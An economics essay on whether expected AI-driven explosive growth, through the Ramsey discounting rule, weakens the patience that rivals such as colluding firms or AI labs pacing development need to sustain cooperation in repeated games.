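# Expected AI Growth, Discounting, and the Patience Cooperation Needs

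## Background: the Ramsey rule and the conditions for cooperation

Discounting means giving a future payoff less weight than the same payoff today. One reason to discount is that people who expect to be richer later will gain less from an extra dollar then than now. Frank Ramsey set out the theory in 1928, and economists now summarize it in the Ramsey rule, a formula in which the discount rate rises with expected growth. In game theory, discounting helps determine whether rivals can cooperate when no court will enforce their bargain. Two firms can keep a price up, or two states can keep to an arms limit, if each expects that cheating today will lose it the other's cooperation later and gives that future loss enough weight.

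Together, these two ideas raise a worry about artificial intelligence. If AI is about to make everyone much richer, an extra dollar of future income should count for less today. Rivals should then care less about losing future cooperation, and agreements that held while economies grew at 2 percent a year could fail once the parties expect a boom. The reasoning is sound, but how much it matters depends on the numbers involved and on what exactly the rivals stand to lose.

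In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing. But each firm may be reluctant to slow down if it expects a rival to press ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to advance. When the leader's capabilities outrun safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh find that a lower discount rate favours pacing, and that the threat of a permanent race can keep both firms pacing, provided neither can hide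 a breach for too long.

In that model, patience helps only because a longer race takes the firms into higher and higher risk, and patient firms give those later dangers more weight. If the risk instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as capabilities pass the safety threshold, the conditions that separate racing from pacing no longer depend on the discount rate. Fudenberg and Koh take the discount rate as given. The Ramsey rule addresses whether an expected boom would raise it, and by how much.

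### The threshold for cooperation

The standard model of the problem is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players meet round after round, and neither can foresee a last round. If they could, both would cheat in it, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. In each round, each player cooperates or cheats without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets R = 3. If both cheat, each gets P = 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0. In any single round, cheating is the better choice whatever the other player does, since it yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a cheater. So in a one-off game both players cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

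Now suppose both players follow a strategy that game theorists call the grim trigger: cooperate until someone cheats, then cheat forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be what one unit of payoff in the next round is worth now. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who cheats now gets T once and P in every round after that:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

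Cheating does not pay if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiply both sides by (1 − δ):

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.

Move the terms in δ to one side:

δ(T − P) ≥ T − R,

and divide:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This lowest sufficient discount factor is the cooperation threshold, δ*. Cheating gains 2 units once and loses 2 units in every later round. At δ = 0.5, all the later rounds together count as much as one round today (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on add up to 1), so the gain equals the loss and δ* = 0.5. Cooperation is worth more than cheating at δ = 0.6 (7.5 against 6.5) and less at δ = 0.4 (5 against about 5.7).

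The threat is credible because cheating is the best reply to a player who will cheat forever. A harsher threat wouldn't help, because a player who always cheats gets at least 1 a round, and permanent punishment already lowers the payoff to 1. So below 0.5, the players cannot sustain mutual cooperation in this game, whatever they threaten.

Economists who study cartels use a pricing version. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, take n firms that sell the same product at the same unit cost. If all of them hold a high price, they share the total profit π and each earns π/n per round. A firm that shaves its price slightly captures the whole market and earns π once, after which a price war drives everyone's profit to zero. Holding the price is worth (π/n)/(1 − δ), cheating is worth π, and so the firms can sustain the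 high price if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n = (n − 1)/n.

For two firms the threshold is again 0.5, for three it is two-thirds and for ten it is 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.6, two firms could keep the full monopoly price while three would have to sell at cost. Cooperation is harder between unequal firms. In a two-firm market the threshold is one minus the smaller firm's share, because that firm gains the most from undercutting its rival and loses the least when cooperation ends.

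Ivaldi and colleagues also turn the threshold into an interest rate. Cooperation among n firms survives at any rate up to 1/(n − 1), which is 100 percent for two firms and 50 percent for three. Those are very high rates, and they run per round of the game, not per year. The size of the market, π, cancels out of the condition altogether, since a bigger market raises the prize for cheating and the cost of punishment in the same proportion. (A market that keeps growing is another matter.)

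### Folk theorems

Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The general results are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the basic one in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version for two players, and for larger groups under a technical condition. They showed that any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it can be reached in some equilibrium of the repeated game, provided the players are patient enough. An equilibrium here is a set of strategies from which no player would gain by departing at any point.

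This result is weaker than it may sound because it covers so many outcomes. Permanent mutual cheating is also an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma above, whether δ is 0.5 or 0.99. In the pricing game, according to *Analysis of supergames*, a set of lecture notes on collusion, firms can sustain every price between cost and the monopoly price at the same threshold. The notes also discuss how much such a model can predict. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does not yet predict which of the possible equilibria an industry will settle on. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and pacing are both equilibria of the AI race over a middle range of disaster risk, even though both firms would be better off pacing.

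So a fall in δ ends steady cooperation only if it takes δ below the threshold. In the example, a fall from 0.97 to 0.7 would leave cooperation as feasible as before. Real rivals are unlikely to face so sharp a cutoff. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that the all-or-nothing pattern is special to their simplest case, and that in richer games, within some range, more patient firms can sustain higher prices. Even there, a small fall in δ should weaken cooperation only a little. Anyone who thinks an AI boom will break agreements therefore has to show that it lowers δ a lot.

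### The Ramsey rule

To see how growth enters δ, suppose a person consumes c today and expects consumption to grow at rate g, reaching c·exp(gt) in t years. (All rates in the formulas compound continuously.) As in Greaves's survey of the debate, *Discounting for climate change*, suppose this person can give up a small amount x now to receive one unit in t years. The discount factor is the x at which the person is indifferent to the trade.

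The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists usually pick a utility function that reduces this to a single number, η:

u(c) = c^(1 − η)/(1 − η), or log c when η = 1.

With this function, an extra unit of consumption adds c^(−η) to utility, so a 1 percent rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra unit by η percent. Economists call η the elasticity of marginal utility, or "curvature" for short. The person may also discount future utility at a rate ρ merely because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference.

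Giving up x today costs x·c^(−η) in utility. The unit received later brings, as the person values it today, exp(−ρt)·[c·exp(gt)]^(−η). Indifference means that the two are equal:

x·c^(−η) = exp(−ρt)·c^(−η)·exp(−ηgt).

The present level of consumption cancels, which leaves

x = exp(−(ρ + ηg)t).

A unit of future consumption therefore loses value at the yearly rate

r = ρ + ηg.

Only the expected change in how rich the person is matters, not the current level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) derives the same expression from the rate at which discounted marginal well-being falls over time. It reserves the name "Ramsey rule" for the further condition that, along the best possible path of saving, r must also equal the return on investment. Otherwise, people could gain by saving a little more or less. This condition is why interest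 rates carry information about the growth people expect.

In an essay on AI and interest rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use ρ = 1 percent and η = 1 as their baseline. With ordinary growth of 2 percent, r is 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 percent. Over ten years the person's consumption rises by 22 percent, so an extra dollar then brings 0.82 times as much utility as it would now. Multiplying that by 0.90 for ten years of pure time preference gives 0.74, so a promise of $100 in ten years is worth $74 today. About two-thirds of the discount comes from growth.

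The calculation is limited because it values only one small unit. According to the abstract of *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?*, the marginal-utility part of the discount rate suits only very small changes in a person's wealth. Winning or losing a race for advanced AI might not be a small change for anyone involved.

### Discounting utility and discounting consumption

In the Ramsey rule, faster growth raises the discount rate on consumption, r, but doesn't change the discount rate on utility, ρ. The rule therefore does not imply that people who expect a boom become impatient. Heal, in *Discounting*, a review of the basic economics, separates the two rates for this reason, and so does Greaves. Greaves's table of official and academic discount rates includes an example, France's Lebègue report of 2005. The report set pure time preference at zero, so that utility in thirty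 years counts as much as utility today, and still arrived at a discount rate of 4 percent, which came entirely from growth of 2 percent multiplied by a curvature of 2.

In a repeated game it is easy to count growth twice, because the payoffs 5, 3 and 1 might be money or utility. If they are money, and the players or their owners will spend it on top of a growing income, the right discount rate is ρ + ηg. If they are utility, they already include any effect of growth, and the right rate is ρ. The two methods give the same answer if each is used consistently. For example, if someone's income is growing, the utility of a constant $3 million a year falls at rate ηg. Discounting that falling utility at ρ is equivalent to discounting the constant sum at ρ + ηg. Discounting the falling utility at ρ + ηg would count growth twice.

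The distinction also has consequences that remain however the accounting is done. Some of what rivals stand to lose is something other than extra consumption. A government that fears for its country's independence, or a chief executive who thinks a disaster could kill everyone, has no obvious reason to care less about that loss because they expect to be rich, and the discount rate for such stakes should not include the term ηg. Whether an AI boom would weaken cooperation therefore depends largely on which kind of stake the rivals face.

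### Explosive growth and the effective rate

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, notes that the world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. He defines "explosive growth" as ten times that rate, 30 percent a year, at which the economy would double every two or three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a stricter definition that requires real gross world product in a year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, to exclude a quick rebound from a crash.

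Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by the end of the century at about even, but warn against much confidence in that figure because it applies growth models well outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Other forecasts collected in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) range from Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30 percent a year by the end of this decade to an estimate of 1.25 percent in total over ten years. The expectations that matter for cooperation are the rivals' own. Two firms that firmly expect a boom will discount accordingly even if it never comes, unlike two firms that have never considered the possibility.

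The definition of explosive growth and the Ramsey rule use different measures of growth. In the Ramsey rule, g is a continuously compounded rate, so g = 30 percent means a rise of 35 percent over the year, while a rise of 30 percent over the year means g is about 26 percent. Both rates count as explosive. The definition also concerns world output, whereas g is the growth of the actor's own consumption, which may be much slower or faster.

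Growth is only one of the things that change the weight of the next round, so it helps to gather them all into a single effective rate:

k = ρ + h + ηg − γ.

Pure time preference, ρ, reduces the weight of future payoffs only because they come later. The ending risk, h, is the yearly rate at which the relationship may end for outside reasons, and it reduces the weight of future payoffs because the players may never collect them. The term ηg reduces it because a richer player gets less from an extra unit of consumption. Stake growth, γ, is the yearly growth of the payoffs, and it has a minus sign because larger future payoffs give a player more to lose by cheating today. The discount factor for the game is δ = exp(−kτ), where τ is the response lag, the time in years between the start of cheating and the start of punishment.

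These adjustments are standard. The lecture notes in *Analysis of supergames* multiply δ by the chance that the market will still exist in the next round and by the growth in demand. Fudenberg and Koh value a permanent race with a rate of the same form, the firms' discount rate plus the risk of disaster minus the growth of profits, although in their model the firms' own actions create the risk. In the ordinary case of 2 percent growth, with no ending risk, constant stakes and a response lag of one year, k is 3 percent and δ is 0.97, which exceeds the 0.5 that two rivals need to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma above.

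## How far faster growth lowers the discount factor

To isolate the effect of growth on cooperation, we can assume that the stakes stay constant (γ = 0) and that nothing outside the game could end it (h = 0). The effective rate k then equals the Ramsey rate, r = ρ + ηg. With pure time preference (ρ) of 1 percent and curvature (η) of 1.5, somewhat above the baseline of 1 in Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's essay, growth of 2 percent a year makes r = 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 percent. Growth of 10 percent makes it 16 percent, and growth of 30 percent makes it 46 percent.

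The assumption of constant stakes fits two rivals whose market stays the same size in dollars while their owners' other income grows quickly. Cooperation is hard to sustain in this situation, which is probably unusual because fast growth tends to enlarge what rivals compete for too.

### How long a breach can go unanswered

The rate r runs per year, whereas δ belongs to a round of the game. To connect them, let the payoffs T, R and P flow continuously, as so much a year. A rival who keeps cooperating collects R a year forever, which is worth R/r today. A rival who cheats collects T a year for τ years, until the other side responds, and P a year after that. Cheating is therefore worth

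T(1 − δ)/r + Pδ/r, with δ = exp(−rτ),

and it does not pay if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.

This is the condition from the round-by-round game, so a round lasts as long as the response lag. In the earlier example, a cheater gains 2 a year until the rival responds and loses 2 a year after that.

Cooperation survives if exp(−rτ) is at least δ*. Taking logarithms gives

rτ ≤ ln(1/δ*),

so the longest lag that still deters cheating is ln(1/δ*)/r. For a threshold of 0.5 the logarithm is 0.69, and at r = 4 percent the lag can be as long as 0.69/0.04, or about 17 years. Besides 0.5, the table uses thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which are what four and ten equal firms need to hold up a price.

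| Growth (g) | Discount rate (r) | δ with a one-year lag | Longest lag, δ* = 0.5 | Longest lag, δ* = 0.75 | Longest lag, δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 0.96 | 17 years | 7.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 16% | 0.85 | 4.3 years | 1.8 years | 0.66 years |
| 30% | 46% | 0.63 | 1.5 years | 0.63 years | 0.23 years |

Two rivals who would notice and punish cheating within a year can therefore cooperate through explosive growth. Four firms with the same lag could not, and ten would have trouble even at 10 percent growth. At 30 percent growth, ten firms would have to notice and punish cheating within about twelve weeks to cooperate.

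Even where cooperation survives faster growth, it does so by a much smaller margin. In the example, the future loss from cheating is δ/(1 − δ) times the immediate gain. With a one-year lag, that ratio is about 25 at ordinary growth, 5.8 at 10 percent growth and 1.7 at 30 percent. The rivals could badly misjudge each other's payoffs at a ratio of 25 and still find cheating unattractive, but at 1.7 a modest error would be enough to tempt one of them.

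### The growth rate that breaks cooperation

The same condition, solved for growth, gives the rate at which cooperation fails:

g = [ln(1/δ*)/τ − ρ]/η.

| Response lag | δ* = 0.5 | δ* = 0.75 | δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 184% | 76% | 27% |
| One year | 46% | 19% | 6.4% |
| Three years | 15% | 5.7% | 1.7% |

Growth of 184 percent, continuously compounded, would raise consumption more than sixfold in a year, which hardly anyone forecasts. At a threshold of 0.5, an expected boom therefore poses little threat to cooperation between rivals who can respond within three months. Rivals who need three years would stop cooperating at 15 percent growth, half the rate that counts as explosive. In the bottom right corner, cooperation fails at 1.7 percent, so ten firms with a three-year lag could not keep prices up in today's economy.

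The lag matters as much as growth because only the product rτ enters the condition. Doubling the lag τ lowers the discount factor as much as doubling the discount rate r. Raising growth from 2 to 30 percent multiplies r by 11.5, but lags vary even more. A secret programme that stays hidden for three years has a lag 36 times as long as a price cut that a competitor spots within a month. Anyone judging whether a particular agreement would survive a boom should probably ask how quickly the parties could catch each other cheating before asking how big the boom will be.

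### Estimates of curvature and time preference

These results depend on η, which economists can't observe directly. They most often estimate it from how people shift spending between years when interest rates change. Rearranging the Ramsey rule gives g = (r − ρ)/η, so a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate should raise the growth rate of a person's planned consumption by 1/η percentage points. Economists call this response the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. An elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to an η of 2.

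In *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, Havranek (2015) collected 2,735 estimates of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution from 169 published studies. He found that researchers too often discard negative and insignificant results, which he estimates raises the average elasticity by about 0.5. After correction, the average from economy-wide data is zero, which taken literally would make η infinite and therefore unusable. For people who own financial assets, the corrected elasticity is about 0.3 to 0.4, so η is roughly 2.5 to 3.3. Havranek considers elasticities above 0.8 inconsistent with most of the evidence, which would rule out any η below 1.25.

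*GATE* (2025), the research group Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could change the economy, uses a lower default η of 1.45 and allows values from 1 to 6. The model's documentation starts from an average American elasticity of 0.594, which means a curvature of about 1.7, and goes a little lower because richer households seem to have higher elasticities. It also cites a separate literature survey in which curvature averages around 1 in economics and considerably more in finance. The 0.594 figure comes from the same body of estimates that Havranek thinks selective reporting has inflated, so Epoch AI's default may be too low.

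Experts on discounting favor even lower values. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed more than 200 experts about how governments should value the distant future. Their answers for η averaged 1.35, with a median of 1 and a range from 0 to 5. Their answers for ρ averaged 1.1 percent, with a median of 0.5 percent, and the most common answer was zero. Putting these averages and the experts' average growth forecast of 1.7 percent into the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 3.4 percent, but the rates they recommended averaged 2.27 percent. Drupp and colleagues conclude that most of the experts do not follow this simple rule when they recommend a rate.

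Advice to governments is weak evidence of what rivals will do, and economists may be unusual people to ask. For the second reason, *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) takes its parameters from data on the time and risk preferences of almost 80,000 people in 76 countries.

A newer estimate comes from the laboratory. Disque, Drupp and Groom (2026), in *An experimental test of dual discounting for consumption and the environment*, had 441 students in Hamburg, Bremen and Exeter choose between hypothetical public projects that paid off now or later. The researchers varied how fast consumption and the environment would grow or shrink in the meantime. With the environment unchanged, the students' choices imply

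r = 3.84 + 1.14g,

in percent. That is more pure impatience and less curvature than in the baseline. At 30 percent growth it makes r 38 percent, and two rivals with a threshold of 0.5 could tolerate a lag of 1.8 years instead of 1.5.

The next table again uses a one-year lag and a ρ of 1 percent. It includes a curvature of 3 to represent Havranek's corrected figure for asset owners.

| Curvature (η) | δ at 2% growth | δ at 10% growth | δ at 30% growth | Growth that breaks cooperation at δ* = 0.5 |
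|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 23% |

At 30 percent growth, two rivals can still cooperate if η is between 1 and 2, though only just at 2, and they can't if it is above about 2.3. If the owners of rival firms have an η near 3, explosive growth would end cooperation between them even with a one-year lag. But an η of 3 is hard to reconcile with interest rates, because it would put r at 7 percent in ordinary times, far above what safe bonds usually pay after inflation.

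Pure time preference (ρ) matters much less when growth is fast. Epoch AI's model discounts utility at 5 percent by default, so this rate corresponds to ρ. The documentation justifies the figure by citing official rates for discounting consumption, which already allow for growth, so the model may count some of the growth effect twice. At 2 percent growth, raising ρ from 1 to 5 percent halves the longest lag at δ* = 0.5, from 17 years to 8.7. At 30 percent growth, it cuts the lag only from 1.5 years to 1.4.

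### Whether curvature stays the same at 30 percent growth

All these estimates come from people who were used to slow growth or who imagined growth in an experiment. Nobody has measured η in an economy that grows by 30 percent a year. There is also some direct evidence against treating η as constant. Disque and colleagues found that their students' answers depended on whether consumption was rising or falling. They reject central assumptions of the standard utility function, which has a single fixed η.

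The extrapolation is less extreme than it looks, however. When r is 46 percent, about 90 percent of the present value of a constant stream of payoffs falls within the next five years, during which consumption grows about 4.5-fold. Growth that fast has no precedent, but an economy growing at 2 percent makes the same change in 75 years, and consumption differs by that much between many countries today.

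*Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, Horvath and colleagues, 2013) compared estimates from 104 countries and found that households in rich countries shift more of their spending between years in response to interest rates. Epoch AI reads this result as an increase of about 0.13 in the elasticity for each doubling of income per person. A 4.5-fold rise in consumption would then raise the elasticity from 0.594 to about 0.87 and lower η from 1.7 to about 1.1. A boom would therefore weaken its own effect on discounting within a few years, which helps cooperation but not by enough to make growth irrelevant.

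The pattern may also have little to do with curvature. Havranek and colleagues found that stock-market participation explains the differences between countries about as well as income does, and that studies of asset holders also find higher elasticities. A household with no savings and no access to credit can't respond much to interest rates, whatever its preferences. If that is why poor households respond less, getting richer would change their opportunities without changing η.

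### Growth through new products

A deeper objection is that growth can bring new goods, which keep extra money valuable. The Ramsey rule treats consumption as a single good, so the value of another dollar should fall quickly if growth just means more of that good. But much of the growth of the past two centuries has come from goods that did not exist before. When Trammell and Jones introduce the problem, they mention the banker Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite an enormous fortune. Another pound was worth very little to him because he could already buy nearly everything for sale. It would have been worth far more if he could also have bought antibiotics.

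The economist Philip Trammell, who has developed the point most fully, imagines in his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare* a society with only one consumption good, horses, whose economists try to estimate how utility rises with consumption. They could learn little from their estimate about a world with thousands of other things to buy. Economists who measure η on today's goods could likewise misjudge its value once an AI boom brings new ones.

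A simple case shows what this does to the discount rate. Suppose people spread their spending evenly over N similar goods, and the value of an extra unit of each good falls with curvature η. The value of a dollar then depends on spending per good, c/N, and not on total spending. If the number of goods grows at a yearly rate v, the Ramsey rule becomes roughly

r = ρ + η(g − v).

With 30 percent growth and the number of goods rising at 15 percent, r is 23.5 percent instead of 46, and the longest lag at δ* = 0.5 rises from 1.5 years to 2.9. If the number of goods grows as fast as spending, the growth term in r is zero. If it grows faster, the term is negative, so a future dollar is worth more than a present one, apart from pure time preference.

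Decker argues in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that if goods improve greatly in quality while their prices stay the same, people will want to save more, so advanced AI could arrive with falling interest rates. Scanlon's *New goods and asset prices* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal model, where growth in the number of product groups raises future marginal utility, encourages saving and lowers the risk-free interest rate. New goods may also explain why people can tire quickly of what is on sale today and still save a lot, as Trammell argues in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023).

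*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) estimates how strong this force has been in practice without assuming a value of η. People who can save at an interest rate i will move spending between years until spending a dollar now is worth as much to them as saving it and spending it later with interest. The marginal utility of spending must therefore grow at the rate ρ − i, whatever goods people buy. For the United States between 1940 and 2024, the paper takes ρ to be 1 percent and puts the average interest rate after inflation at 0.9 percent, so the marginal utility of an inflation-adjusted dollar rose by 0.1 percent a year. With consumption growing at 2 percent a year and η at 1.5, it should have fallen by 3 percent a year, or more than 90 percent over the whole period.

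The average supports the objection less strongly than it seems to, because it depends heavily on the 1940s, when the real interest rate in their data was −3.9 percent. From 1980 to 2024 the value of a dollar fell by 0.9 percent a year. If consumption grew at about 2 percent, that implies a curvature of only 0.45. In a boom of 30 percent, r would then be 14.5 percent, and two rivals could tolerate a lag of nearly five years.

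The choice of interest rate matters even more than the choice of period. Trammell and Jones use the Treasury bill rate plus 1 percentage point. Adding 4 points instead would make the value of a dollar fall by 2.9 percent a year, almost exactly what η = 1.5 predicts. Trammell and Jones also combine interest rates with what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, which shows how much people value the rest of their lives. They calculate that, at the higher rate, lifetime utility in the United States would have fallen by more than half since 1940. Few people would believe that, which is a reason to doubt the higher rate, although the fault could also lie in the other inputs.

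New products distort g as well as η. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) describes an economy that makes only food, with output growing at 5 percent a year, until someone invents the string quartet. The number of performances then grows at only 1 percent a year. As people fill up on food, they spend a growing share of their income on music, and measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent, although everyone is better off than if the quartet had never been invented. Two booms with the same measured growth of 30 percent could therefore have very different effects on the value of a dollar. A boom that mostly multiplies existing goods would come close to the calculation above, while one that brings many new goods might hardly raise r.

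The objection is strongest when the new goods arrive soon. At high discount rates, the first few years get nearly all the weight, so a treatment or machine that reaches the market in year ten does little to support cooperation today. AI might well speed up invention enough for new goods to arrive in time. But if factories expand faster than laboratories and regulators can deliver new products, the early years of a boom would bring more of the goods that already exist.

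### Comparison with the risk that the relationship ends

The effects of growth can be compared with those of the ending risk, h. A relationship may end because a firm is taken over, a government loses an election, or a new technology wipes out the market the parties share. If the ending risk is 10 percent a year (h = 0.10), the relationship lasts ten more years on average. This risk adds 10 percentage points to the effective rate. Each point of growth adds 1.5, so the risk lowers the discount factor as much as 10/1.5, or about 6.7, extra points of growth.

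In an ordinary economy with 2 percent growth, that risk raises k from 4 to 14 percent and cuts the longest lag at δ* = 0.5 from 17 years to 5. Many real rivalries probably already carry risks this large. For them, a jump to 10 percent growth would further lower a discount factor that those risks already reduce.

Explosive growth has a larger effect. Going from 2 to 30 percent growth adds 42 percentage points to the discount rate, as much as a one-in-three chance that the relationship ends within the year. But the same technology could also raise the risk of an ending. If rivals expect AI to make their market obsolete or permanently settle their contest in two years on average, the ending risk h is 50 percent a year. That would weaken their cooperation more than the expected growth would. Unlike the growth term, ending risk also applies to stakes such as a country's independence, because a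 relationship that may end next year offers less future cooperation to lose, whatever is at stake.

### Faster monitoring and noisy signals

AI might also shorten the response lag, which includes the time it takes to notice something odd, become confident that it is cheating, and retaliate. Software that continuously compares prices, shipping records or satellite images could speed up the first step and perhaps the second. Retaliation may stay slow, especially if it requires building something.

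If a boom raises r by a factor of 11.5, the lag would have to shrink by the same factor to keep δ unchanged, from a year to about 32 days. Rivals rarely need so large a cut to keep cooperating. With a threshold of 0.5 and 30 percent growth, shortening the lag from three years to one raises δ from 0.25 to 0.63, which is enough to sustain cooperation. But AI could also help a cheat hide or gain more before anyone reacts, and larger gains would raise the threshold.

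All of this assumes that rivals eventually see for certain who cheated. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares three changes with and without that assumption: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which each player is stuck with its action, and a shorter delay before players receive the information that has built up. If monitoring is perfect, the three are equivalent, which is why only the product rτ mattered above. If the signals are noisy, a lower interest rate still always improves the prospects for cooperation, but the other two changes always worsen them when the interest rate is small.

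Faster news can hurt cooperation, as an invented example shows. Suppose an inspection produces one reading a month, which looks suspicious 30 percent of the time if a rival complies and 60 percent if it cheats. If players end cooperation at the first suspicious reading, they have a 99 percent chance of ending it within a year even if nobody cheats. Suppose instead that all twelve readings arrive at the end of the year, and the players punish only if seven or more look suspicious. They would then have about a 4 percent chance of punishing an honest rival and about a 67 percent chance of catching one that cheated all year.

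With monthly reports, the players could still agree to wait for the annual total, but each would see the running count. A player with six clean readings by the end of June could cheat for the rest of the year at no risk, because the six remaining readings could not bring the count to seven. Annual reporting removes that opportunity.

This caveat probably matters less in a boom than in ordinary times. Pearce and colleagues' result concerns small interest rates, at which waiting a year for better evidence takes little off the value of the eventual punishment. The wait takes off about 4 percent at an interest rate of 4 percent, but 37 percent at a rate of 46 percent. Better evidence helps at either rate. If an AI system cut the share of honest players' readings that look suspicious from 30 percent to 1 percent, players who ended cooperation at the first suspicious monthly reading would wrongly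 do so within a year about 11 percent of the time, instead of almost always.

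## When the stakes grow with the economy

Two firms that sell software to the same offices compete for a share of those offices' spending. If that spending grows by 30 percent a year, the amount at stake probably grows too, and a firm that starts a price war today gives up its share of a much larger market later. This growth in the stakes counteracts the falling value of each extra dollar.

If the payoffs T, R and P all grow at the yearly rate γ and the ending risk is zero, the effective rate is

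k = ρ + ηg − γ.

As long as k is positive, the condition for cooperation is the same as with constant stakes, except that k replaces r.

Growth therefore makes cooperation harder only if γ is below ηg. With a curvature of 1.5 and growth of 30 percent, ηg is 45 percent. If the stakes also grew at 45 percent a year, the rivals would be as willing to cooperate as in an economy with no growth. If the stakes grew at 15 percent, k would be 31 percent, which is lower than the 46 percent with constant stakes but still high.

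### Stakes that keep pace with consumption

The natural benchmark is a market that keeps a constant share of a growing economy, so that γ = g. The effective rate is then

k = ρ + (η − 1)g.

The table uses a ρ of 1 percent and gives the longest lag for two rivals with a threshold of 0.5.

| Curvature (η) | k at 2% growth | k at 30% growth | Longest lag at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4% | −8% | No limit while the boom lasts |
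| 1 | 1% | 1% | 69 years |
| 1.5 | 2% | 16% | 4.3 years |
| 2 | 3% | 31% | 2.2 years |

At a curvature of 1.5, growing stakes undo about two-thirds of the damage. Explosive growth then gives an effective rate of 16 percent, the same as 10 percent growth with constant stakes, and the rivals can tolerate a lag of 4.3 years instead of 1.5. But k is still eight times as high as in ordinary times, so the boom still weakens cooperation.

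If η is 1, growth doesn't change the utility value of a stake that stays at 1 percent of a person's consumption, because 1 percent matters as much to a rich person as to a poor one. In dollars the stake grows in proportion to consumption, c, while the value of each dollar falls as c^(−η), so the stake's utility value changes as c^(1 − η). If consumption quadruples, that value halves if η is 1.5 and rises by about 50 percent if η is 0.7. So a small disagreement about η can change whether growth raises or lowers the stake's value, and the disagreement matters more the faster the economy grows.

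Most estimates of η are 1 or higher, which suggests that a boom would weaken cooperation somewhat even when stakes keep pace. But if the boom brings enough new products, k can be negative without an unusually low curvature. With a curvature of 1.5, spending growth of 30 percent and 15 percent more goods each year, the discount rate is only 23.5 percent. If stakes grow with spending, k is then 23.5 − 30 = −6.5 percent.

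A negative k means that each later year of cooperation counts for more than the present one. k can't stay negative forever, because any constant share of the economy's output would then be worth an infinite amount today. Growth of 30 percent also has to end, since 30 years of it would multiply consumption about 8,000 times. Once growth falls back to 2 percent, k is positive again at every curvature in the table.

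Even a temporary boom can make future payoffs count for much more. With a curvature of 0.7, a stream of payoffs that keeps pace with an economy growing at 2 percent is worth 250 times its current yearly amount. If a ten-year boom comes first, the stream is worth about 570 times that amount, so the boom would give rivals with such payoffs more reason to cooperate.

### Share prices and the weight of the future

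Investors do the same arithmetic when they value a company. If a dividend D grows at γ forever and investors discount it at r, the share is worth

D/(r − γ).

When dividends keep pace with consumption, r − γ is the k of the last table, and a share's price is 1/k times its yearly dividend. With a curvature of 1.5 and a ρ of 1 percent, the price is 50 times the dividend at 2 percent growth and about 6 times at 30 percent. Dividends more than ten years away make up 82 percent of the share's value at 2 percent growth, but only 20 percent at 30 percent growth. In the stock market, patience appears as a high price-dividend ratio, which means that most of a firm's value lies in the future.

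Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, derives a yearly version of this formula as part of a model of AI stocks. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, writes γ for the curvature that is η here.) Leaving out the risk of sudden change from AI, the price-dividend ratio is

A/(1 − A), with A = β(1 + g)^(1 − η),

where β is the yearly discount factor for utility and g compounds once a year. This A is the δ of a repeated game with a one-year response lag and stakes that grow with the economy. The ratio A/(1 − A) is therefore also the ratio of the future loss from cheating to the immediate gain in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1. In the pricing game, n equal firms with a one-year lag can hold their price if a claim on the industry's profits sells for at least n − 1 times its yearly payout. Two firms need a ratio of 1 and ten firms need 9.

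Chen sets β at 0.96, growth at 2 percent and curvature at 4. This curvature is higher than most estimates from household spending. These values give a ratio of 9.5, just enough for ten firms to cooperate. If growth were 30 percent, the ratio would be 0.8, too low even for two firms. With a curvature of 1, the ratio would be 24 at any growth rate.

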